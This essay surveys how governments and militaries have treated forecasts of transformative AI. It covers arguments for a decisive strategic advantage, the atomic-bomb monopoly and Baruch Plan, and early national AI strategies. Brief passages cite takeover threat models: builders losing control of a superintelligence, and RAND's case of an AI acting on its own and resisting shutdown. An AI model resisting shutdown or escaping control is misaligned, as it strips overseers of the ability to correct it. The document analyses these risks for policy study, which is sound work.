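# How states and militaries have responded to predictions of transformative AI

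## The prediction that AI could overturn military power

Since the 2010s, researchers and some officials have warned that sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could shift military power suddenly and permanently. In the best-known version of this prediction, the first country to build such a system gains a lead that no rival can match or undo. In other versions, a company or the AI system itself becomes strong enough to defeat a state. No one has yet built an AI this powerful, so governments and armed forces have had to decide whether to dismiss the prediction, study it, try to build one first, or try to stop others from doing so.

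Writers use several names for the technology, often loosely. Transformative AI means AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Since September 2026, the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI in general, which is a broader meaning.

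Definitions of AGI vary. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, cites OpenAI's charter, a scheme of graded levels, and a reported financial definition shared by Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, each contributor could choose a definition. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. But the distinction matters, because the boldest military predictions concern systems well beyond human level, and a state might adapt to anything less.

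### Where the prediction came from

The prediction grew out of an idea that has little to do with war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

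In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft for a conference on building things molecule by molecule, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" well before it became common (Gubrud, 1997). His definition covered systems that rival or surpass the human brain, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He argued that people set the limits on arms production during the Cold War because they tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A war machine that runs itself would have no such limits, he wrote, and nuclear deterrence would eventually fail in a confrontation between states with such machines or with molecular factories.

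Yet Gubrud doubted that any nation would gain a decisive lead. He expected several powers to develop the technology at about the same time, and he thought the fear that a rival might get far ahead was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals and keep them from catching up. The holder does not have to be a state. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage is relative, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.

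Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had fewer doubts than Gubrud. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological gap between the US-led coalition and Iraq in 1991. He thought the advantage would probably hold even against nuclear deterrents. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after a first strike, and he expected superintelligence to let its owner destroy a rival's retaliatory force before the rival could use it. He concluded that the United States had to win the race to superintelligence and proposed a government project to do so.

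### The argument and its weak points

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this belief the dominance doctrine and reconstruct it from its proponents' own statements. Set out in full, it needs five premises:

1. AI systems speed up AI research.
2. A small lead in time therefore becomes a large lead in capability.
3. The leader turns that capability into usable weapons.
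4. Those weapons defeat a rival's second-strike capability.
5. The loser cannot catch up.

Few people now dispute that AI can help with AI research, but whether the process is self-reinforcing remains an open question. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) noted that people also invest money to make more money, and get steady growth, and asked why investing intelligence in intelligence should lead to an explosion. One participant replied that a mind improving its own design opens a new field of investment, and that modern growth would itself look explosive to a premodern society. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, treats the question as one about returns on reinvested thought and also calls it an open problem.

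Research also needs chips and electricity. Proponents answer, in Amadori and colleagues' account, that AI would speed up the design and production of chips. I find no way to rescue

 this answer from the fact that chips come out of factories, which take years to build: it assumes the fast production that the argument has still to establish.

A lead of a few months in AI gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If capability doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every twelve months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. If the doubling time stays constant, so does this ratio, and the follower reaches each level of capability *L* months after the leader. The ratio grows only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.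 Aschenbrenner assumes that it will. He therefore finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, since those months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

Grace pointed out that until a project's own AI does most of the work of improving it, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Gubrud added that the cost rises steeply the earlier a country tries to arrive, so countries that cannot afford a crash programme may still be only a few years behind. On Aschenbrenner's account, a few years is too late. The disagreement is about how sudden the acceleration would be, and nobody has observed one.

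**From capability to weapons.** James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that AGI would take time to change military power. Even if AGI produced a brilliant idea for drone swarms, people would still have to build the factories, settle the production process, and work the new weapon into a military, which takes thousands more decisions by people who disagree with one another. The history of military innovation also suggests a delay. A RAND vice president told a US Senate subcommittee that adopting a technology matters more than reaching the breakthrough first (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*).

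Aschenbrenner replies that robots would build the robot factories, and that some weapons, such as superhuman hacking, hardly need factories. The hacking reply is stronger because it avoids the production bottleneck. But Fearon notes that disabling a rival's command systems would be temporary, so an attacker would have to follow up with physical force or overthrow the government. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition in the Gulf War lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks. Gubrud had objected to that comparison 27 years earlier, because Iraq had inferior technology, few resources of its own and no allies to call on, so its defeat did not show how a war between equals would go.

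To escape nuclear retaliation, a state needs either a first strike that disarms its enemy or a near-perfect defence. Fearon thinks AGI would deliver neither. The strike would have to find and destroy several submarines at once, along with mobile launchers, bombers in the air and buried stores of weapons. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chances of success. Cheap decoys would make the task harder. If new sensors could track submarines throughout the oceans, the submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs that arrive by other routes, such as those that drug smugglers use.

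Gubrud wrote that seas full of tiny, mass-produced sensors would leave nothing the size of a Trident submarine hidden, and that insect-sized devices could infiltrate a country and disable its weapons at an appointed time. Aschenbrenner imagines a similar attack with mouse-sized drones. But Gubrud expected the seas to become transparent only once an arms build-up had reached saturation. He also expected a threatened nuclear power to respond with more warheads, better hidden, so the attack would work best against an enemy that did not respond.

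Fearon therefore has the stronger case, but it applies only to the vital interests of countries with well-prepared nuclear forces. He accepts that AGI could help an army defeat a non-nuclear opponent or take marginal territory from a nuclear one. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and an attacker with a large enough lead would have no second-strike capability to overcome in a war against any of the others.

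The country that wins a race to advanced AI may struggle to keep the loser behind, because software is easy to copy. Even Aschenbrenner thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or the finished model, and start its own acceleration in AI progress. China could also build faster, having added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Aschenbrenner proposed locking down the laboratories.

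Amadori and colleagues describe a harsher way to preserve a lead, in which the winner stops every other AI programme by force or threat. This requires a government willing to risk war, and the threat is hard to believe if the loser still has working nuclear weapons. Gubrud doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal. He thought that without provocation, a democracy would be unwilling to attack even a big country that had lost its nuclear weapons.

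### A rival, a company or the machine

In the dominance argument, the danger is usually a rival state. A government that accepts the argument's claims about AI capability has two other dangers to worry about, and a measure that reduces one of the three can increase another.

A state's own AI companies could threaten its military power. In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its exclusive claim to the legitimate use of violence within its territory. A company whose AI could defeat the national army would end that monopoly in practice, even if it remained in law. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in Grace's reading group, thought the state was more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets before the firm could seize anyone else's. The group was discussing a project with a billion-dollar budget, and Christiano noted that even a 10,000-fold rise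 in productivity would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. His calculation is now dated, since Aschenbrenner was already writing of trillion-dollar computing clusters in 2024, but the state still has the soldiers.

A government can nationalise a company or project, which transfers it to state ownership, or impose state control, under which the owners stay in place but the government directs what they do. Either would deal with a firm that had become too powerful, but would also put the technology in fewer hands. On this risk, Fearon cites Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who warn that heads of state and military officials, as well as the leaders of AI projects, could stage coups using an AI workforce loyal to one person.

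What Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine largely shares the dominance doctrine's expectations about the pace of progress, but its adherents think the builders of a superintelligence would lose control of it, likely leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. If they are right, a country would gain nothing by winning the race. Aschenbrenner concedes part of this argument, writing that with a lead of only two months, the United States would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly race ahead anyway.

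### Decisive weapons as one problem among five

Defence analysts have generally considered a wider range of problems than Aschenbrenner did. Mitre's testimony of 25 March 2025 drew on a paper that he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had published that February, which set out five national security problems that AGI might create. Fearon made his own assessment of the same five problems.

| RAND's problem | What it could look like | Where the threat comes from | Fearon's view |
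|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A cyberattack that disables all cyber retaliation | Rival state | Too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race |
| Systemic shifts | Militaries that adopt AGI well upset the balance of power | Rival state | Too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI coaches amateurs through building dangerous weapons | Individuals and small groups | Deserves more attention |
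| Artificial entities | An AI acts on its own and resists shutdown | The AI itself | No considered view |
| Instability | Fear of a rival's progress leads to an arms race or an attack | Rival states and competing companies | Deserves more attention, to some extent |

The five problems do not include a company turning on its own government. Mitre warned that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a research firm's summary of his talk. Some experts expect none of the extreme outcomes. In their view, which Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, AI would take over much human work without giving anyone the means to defeat everyone else.

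Instability differs from the other outcomes because it could occur even if the prediction is false. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government convinced that its rival will soon be able to disarm it might launch a preventive attack to stop the rival from gaining that capability, even if the capability is a fantasy. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long, uncertain period before AGI and thinks a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because he thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners.

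Beliefs of this kind also change what a public will accept. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde (1998) define securitisation as presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to *Situational Awareness* and argues that its story of a race for national survival makes such a race more likely. This is a fair criticism of the warning's effect, but it does not settle whether the warning is correct.

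Officials in late 2026 have more reason to take the prediction seriously than Mitre's audience had. He asked senators to imagine a laboratory announcing, within a few years, a model equal to a million elite programmers. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have since improved quickly. METR measures the length of software task that a model can complete with 50% success, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. Its "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. These results support the claim that AI can speed up AI research, but they are much weaker evidence about its ability to find submarines.

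## The atomic bomb, 1945 to 1950

Writers who want governments to act on advanced AI cite the atomic bomb more often than any other precedent. Only the United States had the bomb from July 1945 to August 1949, and no state has come closer to the lead that the dominance argument describes. Stalin ordered a Soviet bomb, while people in the West disagreed over whether to keep the technology inside the American government, give it to an international body, or attack the Soviet Union before it caught up.

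### From forecast to weapon

By the start of the Second World War, scientists in several countries knew that an atomic bomb was possible in theory, and this led five governments to start programmes, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The American programme, the Manhattan Project, began in October 1941 and produced a working bomb in July 1945. The prediction that a bomb was possible was therefore enough to make governments start work on it, at least in wartime and with Germany as a possible rival.

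It did much less for attempts to control the weapon. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Winston Churchill in May 1944, and Franklin Roosevelt in August, that he feared a post-war arms race. On 30 September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, they concluded that only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could protect against the bigger bombs to come. Such proposals became widespread only after August 1945, when the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki revealed the weapon to the public.

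In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada gave three reasons for international control in their Agreed Declaration: the bomb was more destructive than any earlier weapon, there was no adequate defence against it, and no single nation could keep a monopoly. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written for the State Department, called the third claim perhaps the most controversial. Some experts thought that no other country had the knowledge or the industry to repeat the American work. Others replied that competent scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, that countries wanted the necessary industry anyway to raise living standards, and that the incentive to build a bomb was overwhelming.

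The consultants' prediction was nearly the reverse of Aschenbrenner's for AI. They expected the United States to have a short lead and thought it might be worse off once that lead ended, because a country reluctant to start wars would be at a disadvantage when anyone could launch a surprise atomic attack.

### Ownership and secrecy at home

Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* within a year of Hiroshima, and President Harry Truman received it for signature on 1 August. It set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five members. The Commission became the owner of:

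- every plant that could make enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time;
- all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the bombs themselves, which it could make only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year.

Miners could still own uranium ore, but nobody could transfer it without a licence after it was mined. Congress also revoked patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing the material used in them, and promised to compensate anyone who lost a patent or a stock of material.

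The word nationalisation fits this law only loosely. The Commission inherited the wartime plants and bombs from the Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation behind the project, so the law mainly moved state assets from military to civilian control. Companies could still run the plants under contract, although the Commission inspected their work and had to approve any subcontract. Congress closed the field to private owners before any had built a business in it. Truman's administration feared premature use by the military, and according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Commission kept control of almost the entire stockpile while he was in office.

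Under an earlier version of the bill, quoted in Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the government would have released technical information "with the utmost liberality". By August, a section headed "Control of Information" had replaced that provision. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, or on using that material to generate power. Such data was secret from the moment it existed, without an official having to classify it, and stayed secret until the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Later writers called this doctrine "born secret". Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

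A history published by the Federation of American Scientists points out that much of this continued wartime practice, since the Manhattan Project had already kept its work under rigid control. But Congress also barred any exchange of information on industrial uses with other nations until it declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, which had moved its own experts into the American project during the war.

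The Act was partly a response to a prediction. Congress wrote that nobody could yet determine how atomic energy would affect society, but that it expected "profound changes". It also described the bomb's military significance as evident, which probably mattered more than any forecast because two cities had already been destroyed. Any later treaty on atomic energy would override the parts of the Act that conflicted with it.

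### The plan for international control

Such a treaty was already under discussion. In January 1946 Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee on the subject, which appointed five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The other four were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They worked for about seven weeks, visited the plants at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and said they had at first expected only to list alternatives. The resulting report, by Barnard and colleagues, is usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

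Acheson's committee thought that an agency that could only police governments' promises not to build bombs offered little hope of security. The consultants proposed that an international authority should do the dangerous work itself, from raw materials to research on explosives, and leave everything else as free as possible. This would have made cheating easier to spot, because any plant for fissionable material outside the authority's control would have been illegal, and inspectors would not have had to work out what its owner intended.

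Under the plan, the United States would give up its knowledge and its plants in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year programme by as much as a year, and seriously doubted that any nation except Britain and Canada could manage such a programme. The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. The State Department published the report as a basis for discussion, not as policy.

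American policy came from Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman whom Truman appointed to represent the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build any, and he trusted Baruch to protect American interests. Baruch presented his version, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), on 14 June, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". This was securitisation in the strict sense, since he was asking governments to accept limits on their sovereignty that they would normally have refused.

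Baruch kept the international authority but added penalties, which states would agree on in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. The five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto in these cases. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he said. He argued that speed mattered because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported a warm reception in the chamber, but in private many delegates called the veto clause unrealistic.

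Five days later, Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union by proposing a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported by telegram. The two governments disagreed mainly about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to inspection while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

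Soviet papers published with the historian David Holloway's essay *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center) show that a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned in October 1946 that the Soviet position in the negotiations looked weak because it seemed to reject all verification. They also show that Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then persuaded Stalin to support permanent inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The UN commission adopted the Baruch Plan 10-0 on 30 December (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*), though later accounts often date the vote to the 31st. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan. By early 1947 it had failed, according to *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI.

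The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's clause on the veto. Stalin had ordered a crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. Gromyko was an interested party and his recollection came late, but it fits the dates. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it once had, and they think the plan would have failed for several independent reasons. They warn against drawing too much from the outcome, since this is a single case and one large shock could have changed it. Their finding that a government with a monopoly on a weapon seriously considered giving it up is more secure.

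### Proposals to strike first

If the Soviet Union would not accept control, the United States could try to impose it while it still had the only bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell publicly argued for a version of this. In Blitz's reconstruction, *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, the United States would lead an alliance that would grow into a world government. The alliance would press the Soviet Union to join, threatening war if necessary. Russell thought that once Russia had either joined or lost a war, the alliance would be invincible, because a few atomic bombs would quickly end any later conflict. He was describing a decisive strategic advantage held by an international body. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he proposed inviting the Russians and, if they refused, going ahead without them while leaving them free to join later.

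Scholars disagree about what to call Russell's position. Blitz argues that Russell wanted to threaten war conditionally in order to prevent it. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. In a later reply to Blitz, Perkins treats the difference as largely one of wording, since Russell thought the West ought to fight unless the Soviets accepted controls under threat of war.

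The milder description is hard to reconcile with Russell's own letters. Russell (1948) told Walter Marseille in a letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He expected the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe and send most educated people there to die in labour camps. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while", he wrote. Because he expected to have to carry out the threat, it was close to a plan for war. In 1959 the BBC asked him whether he had advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (quoted in The Spectator, 1996).

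*Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), published after the mathematician John von Neumann's death, said his work had strengthened the West in the nuclear arms race. Von Neumann apparently favored attacking the Soviet Union without first offering it terms in an ultimatum. Writers often attribute to him a remark from 1950: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quotation is second-hand.

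Some Air Force officers reached the same conclusion from the limits of air defence. Nobody could stop every bomber in flight, so they thought it safest to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) quotes one general's summary: "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." Fear of Soviet growth added to the pressure to strike first. In April 1950 General Kenney, who commanded the Air University in Alabama, told the Air Force chief of staff that forecasts of Soviet strength were too low (Kenney 1950). The estimate gave the Soviet Union 1,200 long-range bombers by July 1952, but he thought 1,500 quite possible.

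Major General Orvil Anderson ran the Air War College on the same base. Time reported in September 1950 that he gave officers private lectures, three or four hours long, on the advisability of an atomic attack on Russia. When a reporter from the *Montgomery Advertiser* asked him to repeat his views on the record, he agreed, and said that if ordered he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". The Soviet Union had already tested a bomb, so his attack would have come too late to be preventive in the full sense. The Air Force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, suspended him. According to Time's *The Five Nests*, Anderson had said in public what many officers said in private. Time later reported that his next post was commanding a wing in Texas that trained aircraft mechanics.

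Truman's government rejected preventive war on both moral and practical grounds. In a radio address on 1 September 1950, Truman called it a weapon of dictators, not of free democracies. NSC 68, the strategy paper his advisers had finished in April, also rejected it. They expected most Americans to find an unprovoked attack unacceptable, and they doubted that atomic bombing would make Moscow surrender or keep the Soviet army from taking most of Europe and Asia. Professional strategists had raised the same military objection with Russell two years earlier, telling him that neither air power nor atomic bombs could keep the Russians from reaching the Straits of Dover. A larger arsenal would have weakened this objection, but by the time the United States had built one, the Soviet Union had atomic bombs too.

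### Four years of monopoly

Stalin knew about the American project before the bombing of Hiroshima, but the attack led him to give a Soviet bomb higher priority. On 20 August 1945, two weeks later, he put a special committee under his security chief, Lavrentii Beria, in charge of a crash programme. He wanted a bomb and, according to Holloway's account for the Wilson Center, also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its nuclear monopoly. The demonstrated weapon was enough to prompt this response, without any theory about future dominance.

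Soviet intelligence had already obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos. It also approached Bohr. In 1994 the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* published Beria's 1945 report to Stalin on that approach, after a former KGB officer had made the controversial claim that Bohr passed secrets to Moscow. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely followed the design from Fuchs. Without that design, the test would probably have come a year or more later, but it would still have come, because the Soviet Union had capable physicists and had to build its own reactors and factories in any case.

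The lead thus lasted about four years, close to what Bush and Conant had expected. Figures declassified by the Department of Energy (1993) show how few atomic bombs the United States had during that time. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, but the department's are probably more accurate, and Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) uses them for the early years.

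| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Built that year | Total yield (megatons) | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 | 235 |

The United States had few atomic bombs for most of the time it held a monopoly on them. When Baruch spoke in June 1946, it had at most nine by the official count, and it built only four in 1947. On either count, more than half of the 1949 total was added that year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August.

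The few bombs were also hard to use. Russell believed that they would at first have to fall on Western Europe, because Russia was out of reach. American conventional forces had gone home quickly after the war, so the United States relied on the bomb defensively, to offset Soviet troops in Europe. The monopoly did not make the Soviet Union compliant either. In 1948 it cut off ground traffic to West Berlin, and the United States and its allies responded by flying in supplies.

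In terms of the dominance argument, the United States had a lead in time but could not build enough usable weapons before the lead ended. In 1949 the Navy and the Air Force were still fighting over what the bomb was good for. The American lead was longer than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner considers enough with superintelligence. He can reply that he expects robots to build factories, whereas reactor capacity limited plutonium production. The nuclear case therefore does not refute him, but it shows that being first was not enough and that his claim depends on production.

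### The analogy with AI, point by point

Ownership is the clearest difference. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that governments funded and controlled nuclear technology for its first decades, whereas companies are developing most AI and would probably continue whatever governments did. Modern calls for a Manhattan Project for AI refer to a project that the state owned from the start. A government that applied the 1946 Act to AI would have to take over working businesses with customers and foreign investors. The Act's compensation clause, which cost little in 1946, would become one of its most expensive parts.

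Nuclear work was also easier to recognise than AI work is. It needed uranium, large special-purpose plants and, eventually, a test explosion. A data centre is also hard to hide, but it can train a frontier model or run an online shop, and an inspector cannot tell which from the outside. The consultants' best idea in 1946 was to treat any dangerous plant outside the authority's hands as proof of cheating, which works only if the dangerous activity looks different from ordinary business. Even so, nuclear progress could be misjudged. In May 1948 strategists assured Russell that Russia would still have no atomic bombs in a few years' time, but the Soviet Union tested one less than sixteen months later.

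Anyone who stole the design of the bomb still had to make the plutonium. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants knew that knowledge was only one element of the American monopoly, and their report describes it as a way to speed up a rival's effort. A stolen AI model is closer to a finished weapon, because it can run on any large enough collection of suitable chips, so theft would shorten a lead in AI. But easy copying also helps the leader. The United States took three years to assemble its first fifty bombs, while a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a new model as soon as training ends. Scarcity, which weakened the American monopoly, would therefore matter less in a software attack, but it would still limit anything that has to be manufactured.

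Strict secrecy would do far more harm with AI than it did with atomic energy, because civilians around the world already use AI every day. In 1946 nobody knew the commercial value of atomic energy, so Congress could require a report and a ninety-day wait before the Commission licensed any industrial use, with little disruption. The "born secret" doctrine would suit AI even less. The army had kept atomic research secret since the early 1940s, so Congress was mostly protecting existing secrets. Universities in many countries teach how modern AI works. The leading companies publish less than they did when Zaidi and Dafoe made their comparison in 2021, but the state cannot make a published method secret again.

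The bomb had destroyed two cities before any diplomat discussed how to control it. The advanced AI that Aschenbrenner describes is still a forecast, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that future technologies may cause no such visible harm before governments have to decide. The present may be more like the years from 1941 to 1944, when governments were spending heavily on a weapon that did not yet exist and physicists were warning, without much effect, about what would follow. If that comparison holds, a forecast is enough to start a race, but governments will not take up control until after a disaster.

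Once a country has a second-strike capability, more warheads add little to its security, so rivals can reach a point where it is safe to stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI. Based on Fearon's argument about submarines, there may be one, but only for countries whose nuclear forces AI cannot disarm.

The nuclear case is almost entirely about the danger from a rival state. Congress briefly considered the power of private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission to refuse licences that would foster a monopoly, but no company could have defeated the army. The case teaches even less about the danger from AI itself, because a bomb can explode by accident but cannot adapt to its handlers' precautions or resist them.

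The analogy holds best for the quarrel between Baruch and Gromyko. A government that is ahead in AI will want inspections before it slows down, and one that is behind will want the leading country to slow down before it lets inspectors in. In 1946 the two sides failed to agree on which should come first, even though only a handful of bombs and a few very large factories were at issue. With software, each side would have even more reason to suspect that the other was hiding something.

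## National AI strategies, 2016 to 2021

Governments began to publish national AI strategies in 2016, two years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the idea of a decisive lead to a wide audience. Most officials wrote about economic growth, skilled workers and better weapons. They treated AGI as distant, left it to basic researchers, or did not mention it. Yet *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) reported that experts expected superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within the coming decades.

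### The first American assessments

The Wilson Center counts two Obama administration documents as the first US policy guidance specifically on AI. In one, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), White House officials agreed with the experts who thought general AI was at least decades away. They concluded that fears about it should have little effect on current policy, because the government would want nearly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. They still recommended some research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI, a research institute that had long warned about superintelligence, welcomed this as very promising in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

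The officials' reasoning works only if AGI is far away. If it is near, the right policy depends on whether predictions of superintelligence are correct. For example, locking down AI laboratories, as Aschenbrenner later proposed, would be urgent if he is right about superintelligence and a serious mistake otherwise.

In January 2017 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, recommended that the Pentagon support only a modest portfolio of research on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Pentagon already expected AI to provide a military advantage, and AI was the main technology behind its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to stay ahead of rivals with comparable forces. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* distinguished this kind of AI from AGI, which it described as a small research area whose fame exceeded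 its size and success. The scientists thought AI that assists people was much more promising. In passages quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, they wrote that existing weapons with some autonomy were not even a small step towards machines that set their own goals.

Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* notes that JASON looked only at unclassified basic research and was briefed mostly by academics. On that evidence, JASON's advice was reasonable in 2017. JASON also acknowledged that AGI would matter to defence if it advanced significantly, and wanted the Pentagon to keep experts who could track the fastest-moving areas of AI. However, its recommendations did not specify how much progress in AGI would justify changing policy.

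JASON's distinction between AI and AGI has held up poorly. It classed deep learning, in which layered neural networks learn from examples, as AI rather than AGI, but today's frontier models are deep neural networks. The scientists also warned that such networks fail in ways that people barely understand, and that engineers might have no way to validate them for use in weapons. That warning has held up better.

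The Pentagon told Motherboard that it carefully considered all of JASON's reports. These reports are only advisory, so JASON's report shows what advice the department received but does not explain its later actions.

### China's plan for 2030

China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017 (English version in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted China to have a "first-mover advantage". It set goals for three dates, with minimum sizes for the AI industry and the related industries that AI would stimulate.

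| Year | Main goal | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | 400 billion | 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |

These figures are targets for the size of an industry, though people sometimes mistake them for state spending. They imply that the core industry would grow by about 22% a year until 2025 and 20% a year after that, while annual growth in related industries would slow from 38% to 15%. The planners thus had in mind a future in which growth slows, rather than speeding up as it would in an intelligence explosion.

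None of the State Council's dated targets concerns AGI. Some of its research aims come close, including machines with common sense and combinations of people and machines that learn and reflect at or above the human level. But it put these aims in long lists beside smart farms, court databases and care for the elderly.

In a section on "military-civilian integration", China's State Council directed research institutes, universities and companies to exchange AI technology with the arms industry. It listed military uses in command and decision-making, defence equipment, and what the translators call "military deduction", which probably means war-gaming. It did not predict that these uses would let China disarm a rival. It described China as behind the developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, so it had more reason to worry about another country's lead.

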